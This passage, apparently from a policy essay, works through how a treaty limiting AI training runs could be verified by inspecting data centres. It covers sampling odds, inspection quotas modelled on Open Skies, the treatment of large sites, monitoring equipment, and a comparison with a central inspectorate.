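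Inspectors can have a good chance of detecting tampering by checking only a sample of racks. If a data centre has 1,000 racks and its owner has tampered with 50, inspectors who check 60 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. The chance falls to 6% if the owner has tampered with only one, but a large training run needs many racks.

Small states could learn a lot from other countries' reports, as NATO's smaller members did. But a report on a data centre may reveal more than a count of tanks does, and each additional government that receives it could leak it. Suppose each recipient of A's reports has a 2% chance of leaking something important each year. If all sixteen governments receive them, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 28%.

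The members could reduce this risk by sharing only the findings: the number and type of chips, whether the seals were intact, and any disagreement with the host. Open Skies also gave every member the right to obtain the pictures, but an AI agreement would do better to leave detailed monitoring data in the secure computers that both sides had examined. States without their own experts would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions, though they could send an observer to watch a visit.

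### A repaired version

Under a better system, inspectors would visit all of the largest data centres every year and use quotas only for the rest, because a few sites hold much of the capacity. The five largest of the 99 data centres on Epoch AI's list have 28% of the total power capacity.

Suppose 20 of the 120 sites in the example count as large, with twelve in A, six in B and two in other states. The remaining 100 have a quota of 15%, rounded to the nearest whole number.

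| Host | Large sites, all visited | Other sites | Quota for other sites | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 48 | 7 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 34 | 5 | 11 |
| Fifteen other states | 2 | 18 | 3 | 5 |

The total rises only from 30 visits to 35. The 15 small states share one quota instead of each accepting at least one visit, and three of their 18 smaller sites are chosen by lot for inspection. Each of these sites has a one in six chance of a visit each year, so none can count on avoiding inspection, but inspectors no longer spend half their time at small sites.

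Sites would be classed as large based on their capacity. Buildings that can train a model together would count as one site, so an owner could not keep a campus from counting as large by splitting it up. Each site would belong to the state whose company owned the chips, but the host state would have to let inspectors in. The declaration would also name the operator and the main user. The system would drop the territorial limit, since it protects the wrong sites when hosts have only one or two.

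B would have the right to a place on every team that visited A's large sites, including teams led by other states, and A would have the same right in B. This would solve the main problem with the half-quota limit. The limit would still apply to visits to the smaller sites. A could reject individual engineers but not everyone from B.

Small states could form groups on six months' notice and share a team. If they could not agree on who would make a visit, they would draw lots. If two states disagreed about visits between them, the previous year's arrangement would continue for that pair while all other visits went ahead. The treaty would have to state this clearly, because a similar rule in Open Skies did not prevent the stoppage of 2018.

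A small secretariat would keep the lists of sites, run the draws, arrange dates and circulate the reports. It would not employ inspectors or judge compliance. NATO's committee needed only a small staff to schedule 251 inspections in 120 days.

Monitoring equipment would record what happened between visits. Inspectors could then discover a three-month run after it had ended, provided they could tell if someone had disabled the equipment or fed it false information. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already use cameras for security, which makes cameras a simple place to start. They also suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, which could show whether it has hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Members could do this on their first visit to each large site.

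Until reliable equipment exists, the large sites would need many more visits. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Monthly visits to each of the 20 large sites would mean 240 visits a year instead of 20, and a run of a few weeks might still fall between two visits. It could be simpler to station inspectors permanently at the most important sites.

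Whether the repaired version works also depends on how large a training run the agreement allows. At the speed assumed earlier, a site with 5,000 H100 chips could carry out a run of 10²⁴ operations in six days. If the limit is set there, checking 15% of the smaller sites a year is not enough. If three of A's 48 smaller sites broke the rules, seven random visits would have only a 38% chance of reaching at least one of them, even with monitoring records to inspect. If the limit is a thousand times higher, the same 5,000 chips would need almost 16 years to reach it, while a million chips would need a month. Quotas for smaller sites are therefore much easier to defend in an agreement that limits only the largest runs, though inspectors would still have to look for sites that work together.

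Scher and colleagues think large data centres would be fairly easy to verify, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. For smaller ones, the central technical body they propose could coordinate each country's own oversight. A quota could supplement this by letting other states check a sample of the sites that a government says it supervises.

The repaired system would be quicker to start than a central inspectorate, because A and B could send engineers who already work for their governments. Each would see the other's main sites for itself, and either could publicly accuse the other without an international body's agreement. If the secretariat stopped working, the states could still visit one another under the previous year's schedule.

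A central inspectorate would treat the fifteen small states more equally. These states would not have to maintain teams, borrow engineers from a great power or decide which rival's report to believe. The same staff could apply the same methods in A and B, and fewer engineers from rival states would enter the data centres. The inspectorate could also choose all 35 sites without any bargaining over who would inspect them.

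The greatest practical difference is that the monitoring equipment needs attention all year. At 20 sites, someone has to repair cameras, replace seals and respond when a device stops sending data. Rotating teams from seventeen countries would find this difficult. A and B could each station technicians at the other's large sites, or the members could hire an international staff just for this work. In either case, the quotas would govern only the 15 visits to smaller data centres, and the large ones would need a permanent organisation of some kind.
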